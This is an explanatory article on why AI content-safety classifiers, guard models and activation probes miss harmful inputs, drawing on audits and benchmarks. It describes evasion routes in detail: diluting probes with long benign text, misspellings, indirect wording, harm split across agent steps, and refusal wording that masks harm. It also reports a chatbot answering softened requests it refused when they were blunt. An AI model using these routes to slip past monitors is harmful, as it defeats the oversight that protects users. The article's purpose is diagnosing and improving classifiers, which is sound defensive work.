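# Explaining why content-safety classifiers miss harmful inputs

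## What is a false negative of a safety classifier, and why is it hard to explain?

A content-safety classifier is a program that labels a text, image or conversation as harmful or safe. News sites and social networks run these classifiers on users' comments, and AI companies run them on people's requests to chatbots and the chatbots' answers. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful input that the classifier labels safe, and a false positive is a harmless input that it flags. Most methods for explaining a classifier's decision highlight the parts of the input that led to it. This works fairly well for flagged text, but a miss often results from something the text lacks, or from something in it that the classifier does not recognise.

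### Kinds of classifier

To build a fine-tuned text classifier, engineers take a modest-sized language model, such as RoBERTa, add a final layer that outputs a score for "harmful", and train the whole model on texts that people have labelled. A guard model is a language model trained or instructed to judge whether prompts or responses break a safety policy. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guard models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters.

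A probe is much smaller, sometimes no more than a weighted sum. It takes as input the chatbot's activations, the numbers the chatbot computes internally while processing a request. Because the chatbot computes these anyway, a probe adds very little computation. Probes rest on the hypothesis, described in the survey *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025), that a concept such as harmfulness corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes they developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They report that these probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job.

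A text classifier or a probe first computes a raw score for "harmful", the logit. In the simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tried, the logit is an average over the input's tokens (words or pieces of words):

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b$$

Here $x_j$ stands for the activations at token $j$, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps the logit to a value between 0 and 1, and the verdict is "harmful" if that value exceeds a threshold $\tau$. A guard model usually outputs its verdict as a word, but the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe" can be used as a score.

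Some misses result from where developers set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues picked the value that minimised a weighted sum of error rates on a validation set. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2. Attacks are rare, and a filter that keeps blocking ordinary users is not much use. If a harmful request scores just under the threshold, the developers' decision to accept some misses in exchange for fewer false alarms may be enough to explain the miss, but a request that scores far below the threshold needs a further explanation.

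### How good scores hide misses

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags. With $TP$ for the harmful inputs it flags and $FN$ for those it passes,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{miss rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} = 1 - \text{recall}.$$

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide to how many harmful inputs a classifier misses when such inputs are rare. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on comments from news sites and tested it on 4,000 comments, 316 of them toxic. The model's accuracy was 94%, but it missed 120 of the toxic comments, so its recall, the share of toxic comments it caught, was 62%. A program that labelled every comment safe would have had an accuracy of 92% and a recall of zero.

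Current guard models do better, though not uniformly. PolyGuard-8B, which Wu and colleagues single out for its balance on prompts, missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones. Several others, including Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard, missed harmful content considerably more often than they flagged safe content, while the ShieldGemma models did the opposite.

Any figure that pools different kinds of input can hide a high failure rate on one of them. The averaging probe described above had a weighted test error of only 6.18%, but it missed 99.13% of the attacks in very long inputs.

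Some apparent misses are due to the label. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model of the same name, reports that a substantial portion of the model's false negatives rest on debatable annotations. One test set contains fragments such as "Are you doing well today?", which annotators had marked unsafe because of the surrounding conversation. That sentence is harmless on its own, so explaining why the classifier passed it doesn't require a theory of how the classifier works.

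### Why a pass is hard to explain

Suppose a classifier flags a comment that calls someone an idiot. If you delete "idiot" and run the classifier again, the score drops, which explains most of why the comment was flagged. When the classifier misses a harmful comment, there may be no such word to delete. *AgentHazard* (2026) gives an extreme case, a benchmark of harmful computer tasks split into steps that each look innocent. No guard model in the test flagged more than 5% of the first steps, and even when given all the steps together, the best one flagged 27.03% of the tasks. The harm comes from how the steps combine, so no single step contains a phrase to highlight.

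Some researchers have concluded that one should not try to explain "safe" verdicts. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) score each word for how necessary and how sufficient it was for the verdict, but only in texts that a classifier has flagged as hateful. They argue that hate speech is rare and neutral speech is the norm, and point out that it is difficult to say why "I would like some coffee" is *not* hate speech. They connect this with the computer scientist Tim Miller's claim that people ask for explanations only of what surprises them.

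The argument holds for the coffee, but the same principle leads to the opposite conclusion for misses. Someone who reads a contemptuous message and learns that the filter let it through expected a different verdict, and so has a definite question about why the filter labeled it "safe" rather than "harmful".

Only the reader finds the miss surprising. The classifier scores both the contemptuous message and the remark about coffee below the threshold, and nothing in its computation marks the first as an error. We can therefore explain a miss only after someone has used knowledge from outside the classifier to recognise it as one.

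### Fact and foil

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Lipton observes that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and that a cause can answer such a question for one alternative but not for another. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has a famine when a neighbouring country with the same drought does not. India's failure to store food might explain that difference. Miller (2018) brought this work into computer science in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, using Lipton's terms. The *fact* is the event that happened, and the *foil* is the event the questioner expected instead. When a classifier misses a harmful input, the fact is the verdict "safe" and the foil is the verdict "harmful".

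The foil is often narrower than "anything else". *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo, who drank the water because he was thirsty. Thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. Many guard models sort harm into categories, so "why safe rather than a threat?" and "why safe rather than harassment?" may also have different answers.

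Lipton proposes that an explanation must cite a difference between the fact and the foil, meaning a cause of the fact with nothing corresponding to it in the foil's history. He defends this against the philosopher David Lewis's looser rule, which only requires a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. In Lipton's counterexample, Smith and Jones both had syphilis, but only Smith developed paresis, a late complication. Smith's syphilis satisfies Lewis's rule, but it cannot explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, since Jones had syphilis too. Likewise, the absence of a slur cannot explain why a classifier missed one message but caught a similar one that also contained no slur.

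That comparison requires a second message. Miller reports a distinction between asking why one object has this property rather than that one, and asking why one object has this property while another object has that one. For a classifier, the first question is why this message got "safe" rather than "harmful", and the second is why this message got "safe" while a similar message got "harmful". The second question is easier to answer if the two messages are alike in most respects, because their differences then stand out. Lipton sees the second case as a substitute for the same case with a different outcome. We cannot rerun Smith's life, so we look at Jones. With a classifier, we can rerun the case by editing the message, submitting it again and reading the new score.

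A false negative is hard to explain because a great many edits to the message would change the verdict. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, illustrate the general problem with milk that went off because Clover did not put it back in the fridge. The milk would also have stayed fresh if the Queen had put it back, yet nobody accepts her failure to do so as the explanation. A passed message likewise lacks thousands of words, any of which would have got it flagged. Lavelle and colleagues argue that a counterfactual test alone lets in far too many absences, and that the contrast behind the question has to narrow them down. Explaining a miss therefore requires choosing the foil with some care, for instance a flagged message that makes the same point in plainer words.

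Finding a difference may still not fully explain the contrast, according to *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), which translates Lipton's condition into formal logic. The paper supplements the condition with requirements on what the two cases have in common as well as on how they differ.

### Absent, masked and disguised cues

A *cue* is any feature of an input that raises the classifier's score for "harmful". For example, an invented classifier starts every message at a logit of −1, adds 3 for the word "idiot", and flags anything above 0. When someone sends a colleague the message "You are an idiot", the classifier gives it a logit of 2 and flags it. It does not flag three other messages to the same colleague.

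The message "The office is so much nicer on the days you stay at home" has an **absent cue**. The classifier relies on insulting words, and the message has none, so the logit stays at −1.

"You are an idiot, but thank you for the lovely cake" has a **masked cue**. The insult adds its 3 points, but suppose the classifier has also learned to subtract 1.5 for thanks and 1 for "lovely". The total is −0.5, and the message passes.

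"You are an idoit" has a **disguised cue**. A reader immediately recognizes the misspelled word as "idiot", but the classifier has no entry for "idoit", so the logit is again −1.

Masking happens in real systems. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that guard models can learn from their training data to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, so that it outweighs harmful content in the same response. The averaging probe's trouble with long inputs is also masking. If a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 5 per token on its own, and 9,900 tokens of ordinary code around it score −1 each, the code dilutes the request's positive score and the average over the whole input is −0.94.

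The three faults are harder to separate than the invented messages suggest. The classifier cannot distinguish an absent cue from a disguised one (both logits above are −1). Only a person who knows that "idoit" was meant to be "idiot" can tell them apart, and correcting the spelling shows which it is. A single message may also combine several of these faults. Lipton raises the question of how to apportion an outcome among differences that have opposing effects, but leaves it open.

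### What an explanation of a miss has to do

Miller cites the psychologist Fritz Heider for the idea that people look for explanations to get a stable model of something, which they can use for prediction and control. By this standard, an explanation of a miss should identify a cause in the classifier rather than a reason why the text is harmful. It should also let a developer predict which change to the input would flip the verdict, and which other harmful messages the classifier would miss. An explanation that fits only one message gives the developer nothing to repair. "The abuse was too subtle" fails all three requirements because it describes the text as a human reader sees it, and suggests neither an edit to try nor another message to look for.

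Dilution meets the standard rather well. It identifies a cause, the averaging step, and predicts that the same kind of request would be caught if it stood alone. Consistent with this, the averaging probe missed only 13.69% of short attacks, though the short and long attacks in Kramár and colleagues' tests come from different requests, so this compares groups rather than one request with itself. Dilution also predicts that other designs that pool evidence over the whole input will have the same weakness. A more elaborate probe, which learns how much weight to give each token but still averages over all of them, missed 87.88% of the long attacks. When the researchers had such a probe average over short windows and keep the highest result, it missed 3.03%, but its false alarm rate on long harmless inputs rose from zero to 1.23%.

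Absent cues are harder to handle in this way. Adding "idiot" to the message about the nicer office would flip the verdict, but it would also flip the verdict on the remark about coffee. The edit adds a new offence and doesn't explain why the classifier missed the one already there. A more informative edit would keep the meaning but state the contempt openly, for example as "nobody here can stand you". If the classifier catches that version but misses other messages that express contempt without stating it, that is some evidence that it missed the original because the contempt was unstated.

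## What kinds of harmful content do safety classifiers miss?

The obvious way to investigate why a classifier misses harmful inputs is to collect misses, read each one and sort them by apparent cause. Van Aken and colleagues did this for toxic-comment classifiers in 2018, and later researchers used the same method. A reader sees only the text and not the classifier's computation, so this method yields only hypotheses about causes, which experiments must then test.

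### Reading misses one by one

Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021), in *ToxCCIn*, trained a classifier that gives every token $j$ of a comment its own toxicity score $s_j$ and uses the highest one as the score of the whole comment:

$$s = \max_j s_j$$

Harmless words around an insult therefore cannot lower its score, although they can in the averaging probe. Xiang and colleagues compared the classifier's decisions with human labels and described the errors, but gave no sample size or counts. Some of the missed comments only quoted someone else's abuse or used a rude word without hostile intent, and the researchers thought it debatable whether passing them was an error. Others were recognizable as hostile only to someone who knew whom they were about, since a remark about poor reasoning can be a neutral description or an insult. Many writers had also changed the spelling of an insult so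 that people could still read it but a filter might miss it.

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, were more systematic. They had GPT-4 rate comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 10. Five people had already rated each comment, and it counted as toxic if their median rating was "moderately toxic" or worse. With a cut-off of 5, GPT-4 caught 78% of the toxic comments. The researchers then drew 100 of its misses at random, and two raters independently read them, developed a list of reasons and assigned reasons to each comment. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.85:

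$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0.85 means the raters applied the list consistently, but they could still have agreed on the wrong cause.

The most common reason for a miss was that the comment contained no explicit threat or insult to another person. One such comment made a sweeping negative generalisation about a country. This group made up 27% of the misses according to the paper's text, though its table gives 45% for a category called "Missing Attack". Comments that GPT-4 treated as sarcasm or humour made up 23%, and those it treated as opinions, especially opinions phrased as questions, made up 22%.

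These percentages do not tell us how much harder such comments are to catch. For a feature $F$, such as the lack of an explicit insult, the miss rate among toxic comments that have it is

$$P(\text{miss} \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid \text{miss})\,P(\text{miss})}{P(F)}.$$

GPT-4 missed 22% of the toxic comments, and 27% of those it missed lacked an explicit insult. Kumar and colleagues coded only errors, not the toxic comments that GPT-4 caught, so we can't tell whether it missed comments without an explicit insult more often than others. If 27% of all toxic comments lacked one, GPT-4 missed 22% of those too, and the lack of an insult made no difference. If only 10% lacked one, it missed 59% of them.

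They also compared the older GPT-3.5's verdicts with moderators' removals on r/worldnews, a Reddit news forum, and categorized the model's errors. Personal or identity attacks made up 49% of the misses, and at least one of these was an open insult aimed at the person the writer was replying to. The researchers say it is "not immediately clear why" the model allowed such comments. Reading the comments cannot reveal much more about the cause, because the insult is obvious and nothing else in the text accounts for the verdict.

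Kumar and colleagues attribute most of the forum errors to missing context, such as the earlier conversation or shared knowledge about the world. They tested part of this idea on 4,131 misjudged replies from many forums by showing GPT-3.5 the comment each one answered. This corrected 40% of the false positives but only 6% of the false negatives, so the missing comment explains few of the misses. Some of the other misses may depend on the news story under discussion or on wider knowledge, or may have occurred because moderators removed comments inconsistently.

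### Disputed labels

When Kumar and colleagues' raters reread the r/worldnews comments, they agreed with the model on 16% of its false negatives. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) applied a scheme inspired by van Aken's to models that mark the toxic words in a text. It reports doubtful labels in 40.9% of the sampled errors on one dataset and 23.5% on another, counting both false positives and false negatives.

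It makes sense to set aside inputs with disputed labels before looking for other causes of a miss. A search for a missing cue will find one even for a harmless comment, because many different words would have got the comment flagged if added. A developer who acts on that result will train the classifier to flag harmless text.

Labelling errors can also hide misses. If annotators label a toxic comment non-toxic and the classifier agrees, nobody counts a miss. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023) reports only 6 false negatives among comments on software projects, but 46 errors by the human annotators. Its examples of these errors are comments that the annotators had labelled non-toxic and ChatGPT flagged.

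Implicit abuse is harder to label. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) examines subtle racial slights, which writers often present as jokes or compliments. The researchers collected 2,000 posts that contained such slights and 1,264 in which people recounted receiving them. The two groups share themes and some wording, so moderators can easily approve a slight and remove a post recounting one. When non-Black annotators disagreed about a post, the researchers used the labels of Black workshop participants to decide.

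A disputed label is not necessarily wrong, and whether an input counts as harmful may depend on who is asked. A developer who discarded every disputed miss would probably lose many examples of abuse without open insults, since readers are most likely to disagree about those. It is better to keep these misses separate and have people with relevant knowledge judge them in context, without telling them the classifier's verdict.

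### Recall of current guard models

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 open models on 79,331 English texts, of which 43,393 counted as unsafe. Recall ranged from 84.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, with 4 billion parameters, down to 15.8% for MetaHateBERT, a small classifier for hate speech. The size of a model was a poor guide to its recall. Five of the models show how much the results also vary by category:

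| Recall (%) | All unsafe texts | Violence | Hate speech | Harassment | Profanity | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 84.0 | 98.0 | 89.2 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 72.6 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 73.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 57.7 |
| EthicalEye (0.27B) | 60.3 | 18.6 | 48.3 | 89.5 | 92.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 33.3 | 80.7 | 32.8 | 18.6 | 12.1 | 20.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 24.9 | 36.5 | 34.1 | 22.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |

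The labels on many of these missed texts may be disputable. About 73% of the unsafe texts come from a collection of web text. Harsh and colleagues labelled a text from this collection unsafe if its score from Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity rater, was above 0.5. When Kumar and colleagues tested Perspective on different comments, its toxicity score at that cut-off agreed with human raters only 66% of the time. Harsh and colleagues also averaged the scores of each prompt and its continuation but tested the guards on the prompts, so a harmless prompt with an abusive continuation may count as a miss. Llama Guard 4 caught 22% of the unsafe texts from this collection, but 92% of 103 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on chatbots.

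Harsh and colleagues report that Llama Guard 4 missed 18.9% of the harm in explicit categories and 83.0% in implicit ones, and suggest that it matches keywords. But 83.0% is almost exactly the average of its miss rates for harassment, profanity and threats, so their implicit group seems to include profanity. A model that matched keywords should catch profanity well, but Llama Guard 4 missed 88% of it. A more likely explanation is that its policy, a list of 14 kinds of hazard, does not prohibit swearing itself. EthicalEye, a toxicity classifier, shows the opposite pattern, catching most of the profanity and little of the violence.

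Recall by category therefore depends partly on how well a guard's list of harms matches the benchmark's. *AprielGuard* (2025) calls comparisons by category unreliable for this reason and compares guards only on whether they flag an input, regardless of category.

A classifier's measured recall and precision also depend on how borderline verdicts are counted. Qwen3Guard can label a text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as a flag. If they had counted it as a pass, the model's recall would have fallen from 84.0% to 46.8%, while its precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, would have risen from 68.8% to 89.1%. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for both ways of counting. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, counting "controversial" as a flag rather than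 a pass lowered F1 on users' requests from 83.7 to 76.5 but raised it on chatbots' responses from 79.1 to 81.3.

### Wording, language and length

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested whether indirect wording causes misses by comparing indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests. Language models and human annotators checked that the intent stayed the same across versions. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chatbot prompts, and kept that threshold for all three versions.

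Every guard flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect versions and 94% of the blunt ones. The rates rose from 40% to 99% for Qwen3Guard, from 54% to 99% for WildGuard, and from 59% to 76% for the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. This is much better evidence that missing cues cause the misses than the manual codings are, because it compares versions of the same request.

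An indirect request can still draw a harmful answer from a chatbot, so passing it can be an error. Karne tested this with Gemma-4-31B, a chatbot that answered 340 of the indirect requests but only 12 of the blunt ones. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. Two automatic graders compared its answers with the original requests, and for 297 of the 344, both rated at least one answer harmful. The chatbot was most likely to answer the requests that the guards were most likely to pass. The guards caught between 4% and 55% of the indirect requests it answered.

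The choice of threshold explains only some of these misses. When Karne lowered the threshold so that the guards flagged 10% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, they still missed more than a third of the 344 requests on average. Many indirect requests score too low to catch even at a false-alarm rate that few developers would accept.

There is less evidence for languages other than English. *Exstill* (2026) compares guards in six languages and reports that Llama Guard 4 scores 13 to 15 F1 points below Polyglot-DC2-Guard, a 4-billion-parameter guard, in English, and further below it in the other five. The makers of Polyglot-DC2-Guard ran the comparison. False alarms lower F1 as well as missed harm, so a larger gap outside English does not prove that Llama Guard 4 misses more harm there.

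The evidence on length comes mostly from AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, rather than ordinary conversations. *StepGuard* (2026) tested guards on trajectories, the logs of an agent's steps. Average F1 across three benchmarks was 19.1 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and 15.7 for Llama Guard 3, compared with 84.4 for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model.

In this case we can work out a limit on recall. Let $A$ be accuracy and $TP$ the correctly flagged trajectories as a share of all trajectories. Since errors make up $1-A$ of the total, the definition of F1 gives

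$$TP = \frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F_1)}.$$

Qwen3Guard caught at most about 5% of the harmful trajectories in ATBench, one of the three benchmarks. Its accuracy of 53.2% and F1 of 7.3% mean that it correctly flagged about 1.8% of all trajectories as harmful. GPT-5.4's accuracy of 65.9% and F1 of 69.8% mean that it correctly flagged about 39.4%, so at least that share of the trajectories is harmful, and Qwen3Guard's recall was at most 1.8/39.4.

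GPT-5.4 recognised much of the harm from the logs, so they evidently contain enough information to do so. Length was the problem for the averaging probe, but this result does not show that it is the problem here. Qwen3Guard is designed to judge prompts and responses, so the unfamiliar format of an agent's log may account for part of the gap.

A classifier that misses few harmful prompts can still do poorly on the rest of a conversation. In Wu and colleagues' tests, PolyGuard-8B did well on prompts, but its F1 on chatbots' final responses was only 29.89% under one kind of prompt attack.

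### Telling the causes apart

The manual analyses and the tests of guard models suggest eight causes of misses. Most can be told apart by changing one thing, rerunning the classifier and comparing the results.

| Cause | What happens | Sign that distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed label | The input may not be harmful at all | Informed readers who see the context but not the verdict disagree, or side with the classifier |
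| Threshold set too high | The classifier responds to the harm, but not strongly enough | The score is just under the threshold, and a slightly lower threshold catches the input with few new false alarms |
| Policy that does not cover the case | The classifier's rules or training labels leave out this kind of harm | The classifier also passes blunt versions of the same harm, and a guard that accepts written policies flags the input once the policy names it |
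| Missing context or world knowledge | The harm depends on a fact outside the input | Adding the fact in neutral words changes the verdict, but adding it to a harmless message does not |
| Harm spread over several turns | No single turn is harmful enough to flag | Each turn passes alone, but the classifier flags a short, plain summary of the whole |
| Disguised cue | The cue is present in a form the classifier does not recognise | Restoring the usual form changes the verdict |
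| Masked cue | Other features outweigh a cue that the classifier recognises | Deleting harmless material, and adding nothing, changes the verdict |
| Absent cue | The input contains none of the cues the classifier relies on | Corrected spelling and deletions make no difference, but stating the same meaning openly changes the verdict |

Disguising an insult by altering its spelling works because language models read text as tokens, which are often fragments of words. The altered word splits into different tokens, so the classifier doesn't see the ones it learned to associate with the insult. Reliance on fragments can also cause false positives. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, their classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.979 to the last two letters of a misspelled "magnificent", probably because words such as "ignorant" and "arrogant" have the same ending. But this reliance sometimes helps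 the classifier catch a disguised insult that keeps a recognisable fragment.

A gap in the policy is easy to mistake for an absent cue, since both give a low score and leave nothing to delete. The classifier's response to blunt wording distinguishes them. Karne's guards flagged most of the blunt requests, so their policies covered the harm and the indirect versions lacked the cue. Llama Guard 4 did not flag most of the texts in the profanity category, even though their wording is explicit, which suggests a gap in its policy.

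A better policy may fix such a gap, but not always. When Kumar and colleagues removed the definition of toxicity from GPT-3.5's instructions, its recall on a sample of 1,000 comments fell from 84% to about 13%, so a written policy can have a large effect. But as *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) points out, a developer's later policy can contradict the categories the guard learned in training, and the guard then has to override them. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the larger of two guards designed to follow written policies scored 46.3% on an internal measure of accuracy under multiple policies. If a guard still passes an input after someone adds the missing rule, the gap may be in its training as well as its instructions.

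A single miss can show more than one of these signs. Suppose a sarcastic message scores just under the threshold, and the classifier would flag it if someone deleted a friendly greeting, stated the insult openly, or lowered the threshold slightly. Any one of these changes is enough, so the miss may have no single real cause. The developer can still compare how far each edit to the message moves the score, and how many other misses each of the three changes would catch.

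## What can word-by-word attribution show about a missed input?

The simplest way to find out what a classifier responds to is to delete one word, run the classifier again and see how much the score changes. This fails when words overlap in their effects. Suppose a classifier adds 3 points to the score of any message that contains an insult, however many insults there are. If a message contains two, deleting either one leaves the score unchanged, so neither seems to matter. Attribution methods avoid this by dividing the score among all the words. When a classifier misses a harmful message, they can show that friendly words outweighed an insult, but they show much less when the classifier responded to nothing in the message.

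### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Two common methods, Shapley values and integrated gradients, compare the message with a baseline. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of content, such as the same message with every word masked.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. To compute them for a message, you start from the baseline, put the words back one at a time in some order, and record how much the logit changes as each word returns. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

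$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of $n$ words in the message, and $F(S)$ is the logit when only the words in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. In the message with two insults, whichever insult is put back first adds 3 points and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5.

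A message of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of them. The method needs only the classifier's scores, so it can be used on a commercial service whose model is secret.

Integrated gradients require access to the network itself. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline's embeddings $x'$ to the message's embeddings $x$, and accumulates the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each number changes:

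$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A word's attribution is the sum of the results for all the numbers in its embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the line are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

The gradient at the message alone is not enough, because the output may be flat there. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole rise. A similar problem occurs with missed inputs when the probability of "harmful" is near zero. A word that raises the logit from −6 to −4 raises that probability only from 0.2% to 1.8%, so it is better to attribute the logit than the probability.

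With either method, the attributions add up to the difference between the message's score and the baseline's:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and advise developers to check that it holds. They also recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal. For text, they use all-zero embeddings.

The choice of baseline determines which question the attributions answer. They explain why a message scored higher or lower than an empty one, which is close to what people want to know about a flagged message. Someone who asks about a miss wants to know why the score fell short of the threshold $\tau$. Rearranging the equation gives that shortfall:

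$$\tau - F(x) = \bigl[\tau - F(x')\bigr] - \sum_i \phi_i$$

The term in brackets is the distance from the baseline to the threshold, which is the same for every message. If the words contribute almost nothing, this distance makes up nearly the whole shortfall, and no word accounts for any of it.

### Two misses compared

Suppose a classifier gives the baseline a logit of −2.0 and flags anything above 0. It passes two unkind messages:

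| | Message | Contributions | Total | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The office is nicer when you stay home" | "office" +0.1, "nicer" −0.2, "you" +0.2, "stay" +0.1, "home" +0.1 | +0.3 | −1.7 |
| B | "You are useless, but thanks for the lovely card" | "You are useless" +3.0, "thanks" −1.0, "lovely" −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.8 |

Message B has a masked cue. The classifier responds to the insult, which would bring the logit to +1.0 by itself, but the friendly words lower it by 1.8. Deleting "thanks" and "lovely" and running the classifier again would test this explanation. The new logit may not be exactly +1.0, since a Shapley value is an average over many partial versions of the message, but it should be above 0 if the explanation is right.

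The attributions for message A are much less informative. Another message, "You are a total idoit", might get +0.2 from "you", +0.1 from "idoit" and nothing from the other words. The total is again +0.3 and the logit −1.7. The cue is absent from message A and disguised in the other message, but the attributions are near zero in both cases, and nothing in them indicates that the spelling should be corrected.

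If the classifier sorts harm into categories, a developer can attribute the score for the category a reader expected, such as "threat", but only to words in the message.

Negative contributions do not always indicate a masked cue. If the sender of message A adds "Thanks for the lovely card", the friendly words might lower the logit to −3.5. An attribution plot would then show "thanks" and "lovely" as the strongest influences on the verdict. But deleting them only returns the logit to −1.7, and the message still passes. Friendly words explain a miss only if the classifier also detects enough harmful content to flag the message without them.

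### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services in 2024, using about five million queries. Two of their four datasets, Civil Comments and HateXplain, contain mostly explicit hate speech. The other two, ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), focus on implicit hate, and a language model wrote much of ToxiGen. These are the percentages of hateful texts that each service missed:

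| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 51.9 |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8 | 4.0 | 22.4 | 35.5 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28.1 | 10.3 | 42.0 | 63.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.6 | 8.9 | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| Perspective | 20.9 | 20.6 | 55.0 | 75.4 |

The reported miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably wrong. Half the texts in that test were hateful, so the miss rate and the false-alarm rate should add up to twice the overall error rate. With an accuracy of 70.3% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, the miss rate comes to about 54%. The same calculation reproduces the other four services' miss rates to within 0.2 percentage points.

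Google's service also flagged 58% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments and 77% of those in HateXplain, so its low miss rates are not a sign of good detection either. Perspective, by contrast, flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts in ToxiGen. Its AUC there was 82.9%, meaning a randomly chosen hateful text outscored a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. With a lower threshold, it would therefore have caught many of the hateful texts it missed.

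Hartmann and colleagues describe mainly in prose how misses differed between target groups. Most services often missed hate against disabled people. Hate against Asian and Latin American people also tended to go undetected, especially by Microsoft's service. In their abstract, Hartmann and colleagues single out implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people.

For each group they do report a "pinned" AUC, which they calculated on a sample drawn half from texts about that group and half from the whole dataset. On ToxiGen, Microsoft's pinned AUC for LGBTQIA+ people was 49%, no better than chance. For disabled people, OpenAI's was 93%, Perspective's 82% and Amazon's 80%. These three services ranked the texts about disability fairly well, which suggests that they missed some of the hate against disabled people because of where the threshold was set.

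To explain the errors, Hartmann and colleagues estimated Shapley values from the services' scores. They replaced words with a mask placeholder, resubmitted the text and recorded how the score changed. They did this only for misclassified texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain, but it still took more than a million queries. Perspective and Microsoft limit how fast users can send requests, so querying them took two weeks of continuous requests.

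The placeholder makes these values somewhat uncertain. Language models such as BERT learn to handle it in their initial training, but Balkır and colleagues point out that it is no longer an expected input for a classifier fine-tuned from such a model. A commercial service might respond to the placeholder itself, and outsiders cannot know how the service processes it.

Hartmann and colleagues then grouped similar words and averaged their values. "Lucky", "brave" and "health" were among the words that pushed hateful ToxiGen texts most strongly towards "safe". They conclude that the services gave too much weight to positive words and failed to understand the implicit message. They may be right, but the same lists include "steel", "chapter" and "between", which are not positive. Positive words can also have large negative values when the service has recognised no harmful cue for them to mask.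 Hartmann and colleagues do not report how many of the texts the services would have flagged without these words.

Two of the researchers also sorted 1,086 misses by apparent cause. The paper's text attributes about 20% of the misses to implicit hate and 10% to positive terms. Its table gives ranges of 19–28% and 4–9% across the five services, and weighting each service's figures by its number of coded misses gives about 23% and 7%. About 11% of the misses referred to the target group by an unusual name that the service did not recognise, which is a kind of disguised cue. The coders saw no hate in a further 11% and were unsure in 15%.

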